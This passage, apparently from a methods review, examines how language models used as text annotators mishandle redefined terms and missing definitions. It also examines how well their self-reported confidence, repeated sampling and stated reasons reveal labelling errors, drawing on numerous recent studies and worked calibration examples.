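Voting can correct occasional errors, but it cannot select a meaning that none of the model's answers use. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, found a similar pattern when he withheld the passages that questions referred to. Without a passage about American football, GPT-4o mini kept expanding "AFC" as "Asian Football Confederation". It gave a consistent wrong answer of this kind on 41 of 400 questions. On another 175, its answers varied once the passage was removed, so repeating the question does give a warning in many cases.

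In general, agreement between answers is a weak guide to whether they are correct on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers to each graduate-level science question from GPT-4.1, an older model. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Different models also tend to make the same errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors that GPT-6 Astra made on the synthetic questions, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark both models wrong. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency among 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate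 models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Confidence was no better at identifying errors on redefined words. DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.55), indistinguishable from chance. Disagreement among its ten answers had an AUROC of only 0.56. Stated confidence was more useful for invented words, with an AUROC of 0.72.

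Results were more encouraging for Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its own confidence. On contract questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 without definitions and 0.87 with them. The definitions also changed which questions it got wrong, so the higher AUROC doesn't prove that the confidence itself improved. It does suggest that confidence is more useful for finding other mistakes once the model has the definition.

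A small model can help find difficult cases if the right answers are known. Wu and Xiao measured how little probability Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct answer when it wasn't shown the definition. This score predicted DeepSeek's errors on synthetic questions with an AUROC of 0.85. On the contract questions, GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate rose from 1.0% in the lowest-scoring fifth of its test sample to 52.3% in the highest. But the score also predicted errors on words used in their usual sense, so it measures general difficulty. A project can use it to choose which gold-labelled texts to examine, but not to flag errors in unlabelled texts, because it requires an answer key.

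### Where the definition should come from

Giving the model the source's own definition corrected most of the errors on synthetic questions. A definition that the model wrote from its own knowledge hardly helped, even though the prompt named the subject area. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash on the synthetic questions and of V4.1 Flash on the other two sets.

| Questions | No definition | Source's definition | Paraphrase drafted from the source | Model's own definition |
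|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vocabularies (761) | 69.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit glossary terms (851) | 65.7% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 61.6% |
| Exchange documentation (250) | 67.2% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |

On the synthetic questions, the source definition corrected 209 errors and introduced six, while the model's own definition corrected 86 and introduced 79. One would expect this if the model was often writing down the same default meaning that had caused its errors.

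Source definitions may have helped partly because they shared words with the right option. Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions for which a simple word-overlap test found no such clue. Accuracy on these rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the source definition and fell to 54.4% with the model's own definition. Paraphrases did much worse than the original wording on the Reddit and exchange questions, but the writers of those questions had seen the original entries, which may have favoured that wording.

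Definitions helped less in real contracts. They raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 contract questions from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 of the original 320 errors but introducing 83 new ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and one answer depended on a blacked-out exhibit. A model sorted the 157 original errors that remained. It attributed 53 to Terra following a word's usual meaning despite the definition and 39 to defects in the questions, but nobody has confirmed these causes.

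The results were very different on a separate set of 671 contract questions that Wu and Xiao built around the definitions. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the original contract text and to 90.3% with a paraphrase. A definition in legal text therefore seems to help much more when the question depends directly on it.

Many real tasks may not depend on definitions. When Wu and Xiao also added definitions to ContractNLI, an existing task in which a model judges whether a contract supports a statement, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points. In a clause-extraction task, the change was at most 0.3 points. These tasks are closer to ordinary annotation than are questions designed to expose the problem, so the high error rates above should not be read as rates for typical legal labelling.

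When the definition does matter, the model often doesn't have it, because many systems search long documents for a few relevant passages and give the model only those. A search for text about reporting trademark misuse can easily find the reporting clause and miss the definitions section. In Wu and Xiao's contract tests, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages contained the relevant definition. Adding the definition of every defined term that the system detected raised accuracy on 1,200 contract questions from 82.1% to 88.2%.

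### Following a definition and noticing a missing one

A model follows a definition when it applies a meaning stated in the prompt. *Inverse Scaling*, a 2023 collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, includes a test of this. In one question, the model must give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462, so the right answer is 4. *Inverse Scaling* reports that the largest models of the time, including PaLM, did no better than chance on such questions. Current models can do far better. On 1,244 questions from this test, Wu and Xiao found that GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%.

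A model that follows a definition can stop following it when the text uses the word differently. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested this with Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model. They told it to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and it then tended to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray with "letter". Inserting one ordinary sentence about a mouse between the instruction and the question made it prefer "mouse" again. This swap is artificial, but annotation can create a similar conflict when a codebook gives a word a special meaning and the posts use it in the everyday one.

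Noticing that a definition is missing is a different skill, because nothing in the prompt states what is missing. Wu and Xiao tested it only indirectly, through confidence and repeated answers. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested it more directly by cutting phrases from an international standard's definitions and asking models whether the results were correct. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 accepted a version without those last four words, but supplied the missing primary element in its explanation.

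Claude Opus 4.6 accepted just over half of the shortened definitions. The other models rejected 87% to 94% of them, but they also rejected 62% to 84% of the correct definitions, so they were not reliably detecting omissions either. Ejaz and colleagues caution against using language models to annotate text that leaves information implicit.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) offers a possible reason why models don't question a familiar word. Madiraju added unsupported facts to arithmetic problems and gave them to four small open models. Asked for a total in dollars, one model replied that the total could not be determined when the added fact was that Jones was born in Ohio, but calculated $42 when the added fact was that Jones sold each item for $3. Facts that could be used in a calculation, like this price, made the four models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely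 to flag a question as unanswerable. This was not always a mistake, since it can be reasonable to accept a price that the user supplies. The usual meaning of "Trademarks" may have the same effect, by giving the model enough to answer with.

Asking a model whether a term has a special use may help in clear cases. When Wu and Xiao did this, the model's answers separated redefined words from ordinary ones in the synthetic vocabularies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. But on the Reddit and exchange terms, similar answers barely predicted where a definition would correct errors. A model that detects a gap may still answer, as Su and Cardie found with ambiguous questions and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports for questions that lack information.

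### Slang, legal text and jargon

A model may need only a hint to interpret well-documented slang correctly. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked models to define queer slang terms. When the prompt gave only the term, 26% of the definitions they checked from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% of those from Llama 4 Scout were wrong, often because the model gave the everyday sense of a word such as "bear". When the prompt identified the term as queer slang and included an example sentence, none of the 50 definitions checked from each model was entirely wrong.

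Words are harder to interpret when their meaning is private to a group. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 difficult messages from cybercrime-related Discord chats. In "How much djs left?", "djs" meant the department store David Jones, but a model interpreted the question as being about discounts. GPT-OSS-120B correctly interpreted 37 of the messages without context and 58 with the 20 messages before and after. Graduate students interpreted about five correctly with the same context, and about 63 once they could use the full channel history, web searches and a language model. Replacing the model with outside coders would therefore not solve the problem unless they could also look things up.

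None of these experiments tested a model labeling texts with a codebook, so applying their results to annotation is an inference. For well-known slang, naming the community in the prompt may be enough. For private slang, a project probably needs a glossary from the community or a member who can check the labels. For contracts, it makes sense to give the model the original definition of each defined term, along with any exhibit the definition refers to. If the definition is unavailable, *cannot tell* should be an allowed label.

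A glossary of technical jargon written by the model may only restate the model's default meanings, so someone who knows the field should check it against the source. Each entry should also state where its meaning applies. In Wu and Xiao's tests, glossaries sometimes led models to apply a special meaning where the usual one was right, and stating the scope reduced some of these errors. The codebook's own labels need similar care, because a model applies its own concept of a word such as "toxic".

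## What self-reported confidence reveals

Researchers who can't check every label often ask the model to rate its confidence in each one, then review only the labels with low ratings. If the model fills in missing information with a hallucinated assumption but still gives the label a high rating, nobody reviews it.

### Ways to measure confidence

To collect self-reported confidence, researchers add a line to the annotation prompt asking for a number from 0 to 100 along with the label. The model might answer "*supports*, 95". Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, checked whether the extra line changes the labels. On three trial tasks, accuracy typically rose or fell by 1.7 percentage points, and by 11.4 points at most.

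The model writes the number as text, just as it writes the label, so nothing guarantees that a calculation lies behind it. Token probabilities are closer to the model's workings. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model scores every possible next token before it produces one. If the labels are A, B and C, with scores ℓ, the probability of A is

p(A) = exp(ℓ_A) / [exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B) + exp(ℓ_C)]

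Commercial services often withhold token probabilities. None of the services that Ibrahim and Zaki used to access 19 language models returned usable ones. Token probabilities also depend on any reasoning the model writes before answering, so they can be close to 1 even for an ambiguous post.

Researchers can also request the same label several times and count the answers, as Wu and Xiao did with their questions on redefined words. If seven of ten answers are *supports* and three are *opposes*, agreement is 70%. Some researchers instead report the entropy, which here is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or 0.88 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers were the same and 1 if they split evenly.

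### Calibration error

Expected calibration error summarises how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort the n labels into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model produces ten labels, which are split into two bins, below and above 75% confidence. Four labels have 60% confidence and three of them are right, so the gap is |0.75 − 0.60| = 0.15. Six labels have 90% confidence and three of them are right, so the gap is |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.40. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.30. The model's confidence was too low in the lower bin and too high in the upper one, and both gaps add to the total.

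A model that reports 60% confidence in every label and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify mistakes.

### Certainty within one reading

A more basic problem is that the model may report a different probability from the one the researcher wants. The researcher wants the probability that the label is right given the text, P(y | x). A model that has settled on a reading a may instead report the probability that the label is right given both the text and that reading, P(y | x, a). For the parking post, the first probability is 54.5% and the second is 95%, so a reported confidence of 95% would be reasonable for the second but too high for the first.

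With enough gold labels, this error shows up as miscalibration. If a model labelled 100 posts like that one as *supports* with 95% confidence, only about 55 of the labels would be right, a calibration error of roughly 0.4. But such posts are usually a small part of a dataset. Suppose 950 of 1,000 posts are plain and 50 resemble the parking post, and the model gives 95% confidence to every label. If it is right on 95% of the plain posts, its overall accuracy is 93% and its calibration error is 0.02, an excellent score even though its confidence is about 40 points too high on the other 50 posts.

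The score also misses the problem entirely if the coders filled the gap in the same way as the model.

### Confidence on social science tasks

In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki ran the broadest test of confidence in annotation, giving 19 language models 18 zero-shot labelling tasks with 7,977 texts in total. The tasks came from an earlier benchmark by Ziems and colleagues and included stance, humour, politeness, misinformation and political ideology. Three tasks served as a pilot, and the main results cover the other 15.

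They also tested Jev, the TypeSafe model whose confidence was more useful on contract questions once it had the definitions. Jev is a decision model that takes a question with a fixed list of labels and returns one label, a probability for each label, and a confidence score. It writes no text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev to give calibrated answers but has not published the method.

The table shows Jev and six of the 19 language models. Each figure is the median across the tasks.

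| Model | Calibration error | Labels with confidence of at least 90% | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

Jev had a lower calibration error than 16 of the 19 language models, but the three Claude models in the table had lower errors than Jev just by stating their confidence as a number. Earlier research had generally found that models overstate their confidence when they report it this way, and most of the models in the table still did. GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least 90% confidence in most of its labels, and more than a third of those labels were wrong.

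Better labelling doesn't explain the Claude models' advantage in calibration. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median macro-F1, yet its calibration error was nearly three times that of Claude Opus 5. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that some developers' later training now rewards accurate self-assessment, but they didn't test this.

The lead is also less secure than it appears in the table. Language models favour a few round numbers, which affects how their labels fall into bins. When Ibrahim and Zaki used bins with equal numbers of labels, Claude Sonnet 5's error doubled to 0.156, about the same as Jev's, while Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead at 0.089. DeepSeek V3.2 returned a negative number for 55% of the texts, apparently to decline the question, so its score covers only the other 45%.

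Temperature scaling, a simple correction, reduces overconfidence. It converts each stated confidence p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back to a probability. Ibrahim and Zaki chose T for each model using the three pilot tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, T was 3.16, which turns a stated 95% into about 72%. The model's median calibration error on the other tasks fell from 0.233 to 0.076. For Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, it fell from 0.312 to 0.060.

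Correcting the confidence scores helps a researcher estimate how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't help find them, because the labels keep the same ranking by confidence. A plain post and the parking post that both had 95% confidence would both now have 72%.

### Confident and near chance

All the models did poorly on one task, which was to judge whether a reply in an online peer-support conversation explores the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. The gold labels were split evenly among the three labels, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Jev was right 37% of the time. It reported at least 90% confidence in 78% of its labels, but only 38% of those were right.

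Jev labelled 422 of the 498 replies as showing no exploration, including 136 of the 166 that the coders had marked as strong. Gemini 3.8 Flash did much the same. The language models' calibration errors on this task ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, and the Claude models that did best overall were all above 0.5.

The replies seem to contain enough information to predict the coders' labels, so missing information is an unlikely cause. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that Ziems and colleagues trained on labelled examples, scored a macro-F1 of 0.716 on this task, while the best zero-shot model scored 0.314. The zero-shot models probably lacked the coders' standard for "exploration". If so, they confidently applied a stricter meaning of their own. Nobody has tested this directly, and a trained model can also exploit quirks of a dataset.

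Good calibration on one task did not reliably predict good calibration on another. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.032 for the ideology of news articles, 0.272 for features of Indian English and 0.514 for empathy. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected Jev to do worse than usual on Indian English, but its error there was 0.063, the lowest of any model in the main comparison. They recommend checking a model's confidence against a small gold-labelled sample for each concept before relying on it.

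### Passing doubtful labels to another model

Even imperfect confidence can save money. Jev labelled all 7,977 texts for $0.21, while the language models cost between $0.34 and $62.99. It was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, by a median of 11.6 points of macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore kept Jev's confident labels and sent the other texts to a language model.

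With an 80% confidence threshold and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model, the combination cost 56% as much as Gemini alone, and its median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini. With a 50% threshold and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, the combination cost 27% as much as Haiku alone, and its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 62.2% for Haiku. The combination could be more accurate than Haiku alone because the two models made different mistakes.

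These gains depend on the difficult texts reaching the second model. On the empathy task, a threshold of 90% would keep 78% of Jev's labels, and 62% of those were wrong. Nearly half of the dataset's labels would be errors that no second model had checked. Sending more texts to a second model wouldn't have helped much, since the other models had the same problem.

### Ratings and a proposed correction

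Many social science projects need a rating rather than a category. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, including politeness, formality and hate speech. A rating counted as correct if it fell within a set tolerance of the human rating, such as 10 points, and the models estimated the chance that their ratings were correct. The models included GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and several small open models, all now dated.

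Self-reported confidence was poorly calibrated throughout, with average errors between 0.34 and 0.54. These figures are not comparable with Ibrahim and Zaki's, because matching a human rating to within a few points is a different task from choosing a category. The variation between concepts is more informative. GPT-5-mini's error was 0.08 for offensiveness and 0.78 for hate speech, although a researcher might well expect the two concepts to behave alike. GPT-5-mini's ordering of texts was the closest to the human coders', but its confidence was less well calibrated than GPT-5-nano's.

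On a smaller sample, repeated sampling gave a higher calibration error than self-reported confidence for seven of the eight models. A model can apply its own version of a politeness scale consistently and still be far from the human ratings. For the open models that supplied token probabilities, averaging those of the rating gave the lowest errors, down to 0.18. Part of this advantage may be an accident of the set-up. Probability is spread across neighbouring numbers, so any exact rating gets a low probability, and the models' accuracy was also low.

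Wang, Deng and Yang also tested the effect of discarding low-confidence labels. GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from US Federal Reserve meeting minutes according to whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers then estimated how this stance changed with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's labels, and 0.026 with only those above 90% confidence. Filtering therefore moved the estimate further from the human result, though some of that drop may come from the mix of sentences that remained, since the human estimate used every sentence.

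The proposed correction trains a small model, BERT, on the large model's ratings and confidence. The method divides the rating scale into ten or eleven classes. If GPT-5-nano gives a rating of 72 with 80% confidence, the class containing 72 gets a probability of 80% and the others share the remaining 20% equally. BERT learns to predict these probabilities from the text, and its predictions then serve as the confidence. Across nine datasets, the average calibration error fell from 0.403 to 0.228.

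The method needs no human labels for training, but this limits the errors it can correct. BERT can learn that GPT-5-nano tends to be uncertain about a certain kind of text, but not that GPT-5-nano missed a reading entirely. If GPT-5-nano treats a sarcastic compliment as sincere, the training data gives the sarcastic rating no more weight than any other rating it did not choose. The improvement was also uneven, and the error for hate speech was still 0.468 after the correction.

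### When no listed answer is right

None of these tests deliberately removed something to see whether confidence would fall. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) came closer. It used 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

The five models, all older ones, seldom chose it. GPT-4o chose it most often, on 38% of the questions, and GPT-5 chose it on 19%. Changing the options lowered GPT-5's average confidence from 81% to 69%, which was far too small a drop, and its calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.600. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with high confidence, which the study set at 80%, on 43% of the questions, and GPT-5 did so on 19%.

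The questions themselves were still complete, so a doctor could work out the correct answer, find it missing from the list, and reasonably hesitate to call the information insufficient. The experiment most resembles annotation with a codebook that lacks the right label. It shows that a model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions but badly calibrated when the list omits the correct answer. It doesn't show how confidence responds when the text leaves out a fact.

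Another part of the study kept the correct option and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Reported confidence barely changed. Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret this as a failure to register uncertainty, but no details were missing, so a model was arguably right to ignore the warnings. For annotation, the finding suggests that a general reminder that "some texts may be unclear" will have little effect on reported confidence.

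Token probabilities sometimes showed uncertainty that the model's stated confidence did not. When the correct option was removed, Mistral 7B, a small open model, reported an average confidence of 99.8%, but the average token probability of its answers was 66%. GPT-4o's two figures were almost the same, at 86% and 88%, so its token probabilities gave no further sign of uncertainty.

### When the prompt contains the evidence

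Confidence worked much better in a study of language typology, the classification of languages by their structure. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, asked models whether a language has a given feature. The prompt included the language's other known features, whether related and neighbouring languages have the feature in question, and counts of how many of them do and don't.

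Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, reported low, medium or high confidence on 180 of these questions. The percentages in the study correspond to the following counts.

| Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| Medium | 76 of 79 | 96% |
| High | 73 of 73 | 100% |

Five people answered the same questions from the same prompts, and their majority answers were almost always right, which confirms that the prompts contained enough evidence. All 73 high-confidence answers were correct, but 73 is too few to show that high confidence is always safe. If the true error rate were 4%, 73 correct answers in a row would still occur about one time in twenty.

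A likely reason for the success is that the prompt contained the grounds for doubt. When three related languages have a feature and two lack it, the prompt shows that the answer is uncertain. The post about St Brendan's has no such conflict, because it doesn't mention who owns the hospital. The study reports confidence only for prompts with full evidence, so it can't show whether Llama would have become less confident without it. On a larger set of 1,200 questions, Llama's macro-F1 did fall, from 0.909 with all the evidence to 0.465 with only the language's name, family and region.

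### Whether reasoning improves the number

If confidence reflects only the possibilities a model has considered, letting it reason first should make its confidence more reliable. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested this on 270 factual and mathematical questions with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model. The researchers controlled how much the model wrote before answering by cutting its reasoning off at a set length or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue.

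Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so part of the change could come from the model getting different questions wrong. But on questions that only required recalling a fact, longer reasoning improved AUROC without improving accuracy.

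Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with the entropy of ten short answers, after grouping answers that meant the same thing. Ten answers use more tokens than one, so they also gave the reasoning model a similar budget, about 220 tokens per question. With this budget, AUROC on factual recall was 0.84 for stated confidence and 0.89 for entropy, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures. Across all the questions, the difference was clearer, with 0.72 for stated confidence and 0.88 for entropy, though reasoning gave more accurate answers.

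Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning, without the final answer, to GPT-4o mini and asked it to estimate the answer and how uncertain it was. At about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o mini's estimates identified wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.85. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden sense of certainty to report, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down. The evidence fits this but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.57 and so often differed on individual questions.

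When a model annotates a post, reasoning that compares a sincere and a sarcastic reading gives it grounds for uncertainty, while reasoning that starts with "the author welcomes the charge" may only make it more confident in its first reading. It is therefore sensible to prompt for alternative readings before the label and the confidence score, but Podolak and Verma didn't test this, and each of their questions had one accepted answer.

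### Which assumptions confidence can flag

Low confidence can flag an assumption that the model is unsure about. One of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks asked whether a conversation would later turn toxic. The opening of a conversation can't settle that, and the question makes it obvious that information is missing. Claude Opus 5 was right only 61% of the time, but its calibration error was 0.073. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was at most about 68%. A careful coder would also report low confidence here. Jev was right 57% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.302, so even obviously missing information doesn't guarantee low confidence.

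Self-reported confidence doesn't reveal an assumption when the model considers only one interpretation, as can happen when a word is familiar or a category seems clear. The empathy labels are probably one example. Redefined common words are another, and on those DeepSeek V4 Flash's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model again, scaling down its confidence scores or training a smaller model on them doesn't introduce a second interpretation.

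A low confidence score is therefore a good reason to check a text, but a high score is weak evidence that the text supports its label. To measure how weak, a project can include texts whose correct label is *cannot tell* in its gold-labelled sample, in roughly the same proportion as in the full dataset, and report the model's confidence on them separately. Otherwise a good average can hide the results for these texts, as it did for the 50 posts in the example above.

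## What the stated reasons reveal

A model's written reason for a label sometimes shows what the model assumed, which a confidence score can't do. Suppose the model that labelled the St Brendan's post *public* also wrote: "A four-hour wait is typical of an underfunded public hospital." The post mentions the wait but not funding or ownership, so comparing the reason with the post shows that the model added both. Other reasons add a motive the writer never expressed, or an event the text doesn't report.

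### Checking the premises

The two-part definition of a hallucinated assumption suggests a way to look for one:

1. Ask the model for a label and the reasons for it.
2. Write out each premise in the reasons as a separate sentence.
3. Mark which premises the text or the codebook supports.
4. For each unsupported premise, make two copies of the text, and add the premise to one and its opposite to the other. Both additions must fit everything the text already says.
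5. Have the model label both copies. If the labels differ, and the original label matches the copy with the premise added, the model labelled the original as if the premise were true.

This is a proposal, not an established method, though researchers have tested similar steps separately.

Suppose a housing association uses a model to read messages about damage to its properties and label the damage *deliberate*, *accidental* or *cannot tell*. Its codebook says to code damage as *deliberate* if the person carried on after a warning, and otherwise to code intent only if the message makes it clear. An invented message reads: "The boy next door has put his football through our greenhouse again. Third pane this summer." The model answers *deliberate* and explains: "He keeps breaking panes, and he carried on after the neighbours warned him."

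| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| The boy broke a pane with his football | The message |
| He has done it before | The message ("again") |
| The neighbours had warned him | None |
| Damage after a warning counts as deliberate | The codebook |

Only the warning lacks support, so one copy of the message gets the extra sentence "We've warned him twice", and the other gets "We've never said a word to him about it". If the model labels the first copy *deliberate* and the second *cannot tell*, its original label depended on a warning that nobody had mentioned.

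Any extra sentence can change a label, so it helps to make a third copy with an irrelevant addition, such as "The greenhouse is behind the garage", and to label each copy several times. The check can confirm an assumption, but it can't show that a label is free of assumptions. Even if the warning makes no difference, the label may still rest on something the reasons left out, such as a belief that nobody breaks three panes by accident.

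Two published tests resemble the last two steps. *Position* (2026) describes one that changes the factors in the input that a model's reasoning treated as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) keeps the input the same and has the model edit its own explanation to support a different label. The model then labels the item again in a new session with the edited explanation in the prompt. If the label flips, the original explanation counts as faithful. Altering the input works better for finding assumptions, because a model may follow any explanation it is given.

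Someone still has to judge which premises the text supports. A second model could do this more cheaply, but it may make the same default assumptions as the first. In the mutual fund studies, the AI judge passed most of the answers that relied on one unstated reading of the question.

### Finding wrong labels from the wording alone

Reading reasons by hand is slow, so Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, trained a program to find wrong labels from the reasons alone. They used 63 transcripts of school mathematics lessons that trained educators had already labelled for six "talk moves". These are ways of steering a discussion, such as repeating a student's exact words ("restating") or asking students to explain their thinking ("pressing for reasoning"). GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then labelled the transcripts zero-shot,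 using the codebook's definitions, and gave a short reason whenever they found a move. This produced 30,300 labels with reasons, and several models often labelled the same remark.

The detector used only the words of each reason, not what the teacher said, and gave distinctive words more weight. A random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) learned which words went with correct labels. The researchers trained it on 80% of the reasons and tested it on the other 6,110, which came from different transcripts. Its F1 was 0.83 and its accuracy was 81%.

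The detector's F1 of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 54% of the test items were positives, so a program that called every item positive would score about 0.70. Ahtisham and colleagues describe the positives inconsistently, but their discussion of recall implies that positives were the correct labels. If so, the detector caught about 76% of the wrong labels, and about 82% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The 82% depends on how common errors are, and almost half the labels in this test were wrong. If only 10% were wrong and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 37% of the labels it flagged would be wrong.

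F1 was above 0.85 for reasons from GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, perhaps because Claude's reasons for wrong labels read more like its reasons for right ones. With a separate detector for each move, F1 was 0.86 for pressing students to be accurate, 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to respond to one another's ideas. The two moves with low scores require more interpretation and are the ones a researcher would most want help with.

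Reasons for wrong labels were about five times as likely as those for correct labels to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could", and they were longer for most moves. Reasons for correct labels contained more causal words such as "because", but these made up fewer than one word in 500 in both groups, so they don't help in judging a single reason.

Hedging differs from making an assumption. Ahtisham and colleagues illustrate hedging with a case where Gemini justified a wrong label by writing that the teacher was clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The "might" is part of the mathematics lesson and doesn't express doubt about the label. Conversely, the sentence about the underfunded public hospital contains an assumption but no hedge.

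Much of what the detector learned seems to be signs of misapplied definitions. The codebook defines restating as exact repetition, so "verbatim" in a stated reason predicted a correct label and "rephrase" predicted a wrong one. A model that labels a remark as restating and explains that the teacher changed the words has contradicted the codebook, but it hasn't necessarily invented anything.

The models gave reasons only when they found a move, so the detector can catch moves they wrongly reported but not ones they missed. A project could avoid this by requesting a reason for every label, including "none". The detector also needs gold labels for training, and the words it learned from mathematics lessons may not work for other texts.

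### What people found when they read the reasons

In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), six models, all now dated, marked passages in texts and gave each a label and a reason. Their tasks included finding errors in machine-written summaries of data and propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers checked 216 of these annotations by hand and judged 49.5% of the labels and 50.5% of the reasons fully correct. The work was hard for people too, with 45% of 108 crowd-worker annotations on the summaries correct.

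Many of the wrong annotations marked a real problem but put it in the wrong category. Others were misreadings rather than hallucinated assumptions, as when a model claimed wind speed measurements didn't exist although they did. Occasionally a model, usually GPT-4o, marked a passage as an error while explaining that it was correct. Asking for reasons had little effect on the labels. In a trial with two of the models, removing the request changed F1 from 0.20 to 0.22 for one and from 0.25 to 0.24 for the other.

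Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Council of LLMs*, studied propaganda in 400 sentences from news articles and social media. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 often labelled sentences as propaganda when the gold label was neutral, and the researchers sorted these disagreements into three groups based on the models' stated reasons. Some reasons were defensible readings of the sentence. Others matched a definition but overreached, such as calling a sentence an "appeal to authority" when it merely described a man as a firearms expert. The rest were unconvincing, such as treating the word "freedom" as emotive language when it was part of a website's name. The paper gives examples of each group but no counts.

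A defensible reason can still contain an unsupported premise. One sentence in that group was "The unfortunate Dowden suffers from memory loss." The model labelled it as name-calling, and its stated reason was that the writer used "unfortunate" to influence how readers saw Dowden. Nothing in the sentence shows that motive, and a sympathetic writer could have used the same word. Because propaganda depends partly on purpose, a premise check would mark the assumed motive as unsupported and test it.

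Some invented evidence is easier to catch, because a program can search the text for every phrase quoted in a reason and flag those it can't find. In another reason, the model quoted "call to a specific Carmel", which does not appear in the sentence printed beside it. The phrase may have come from a neighbouring sentence, or the model may have made it up.

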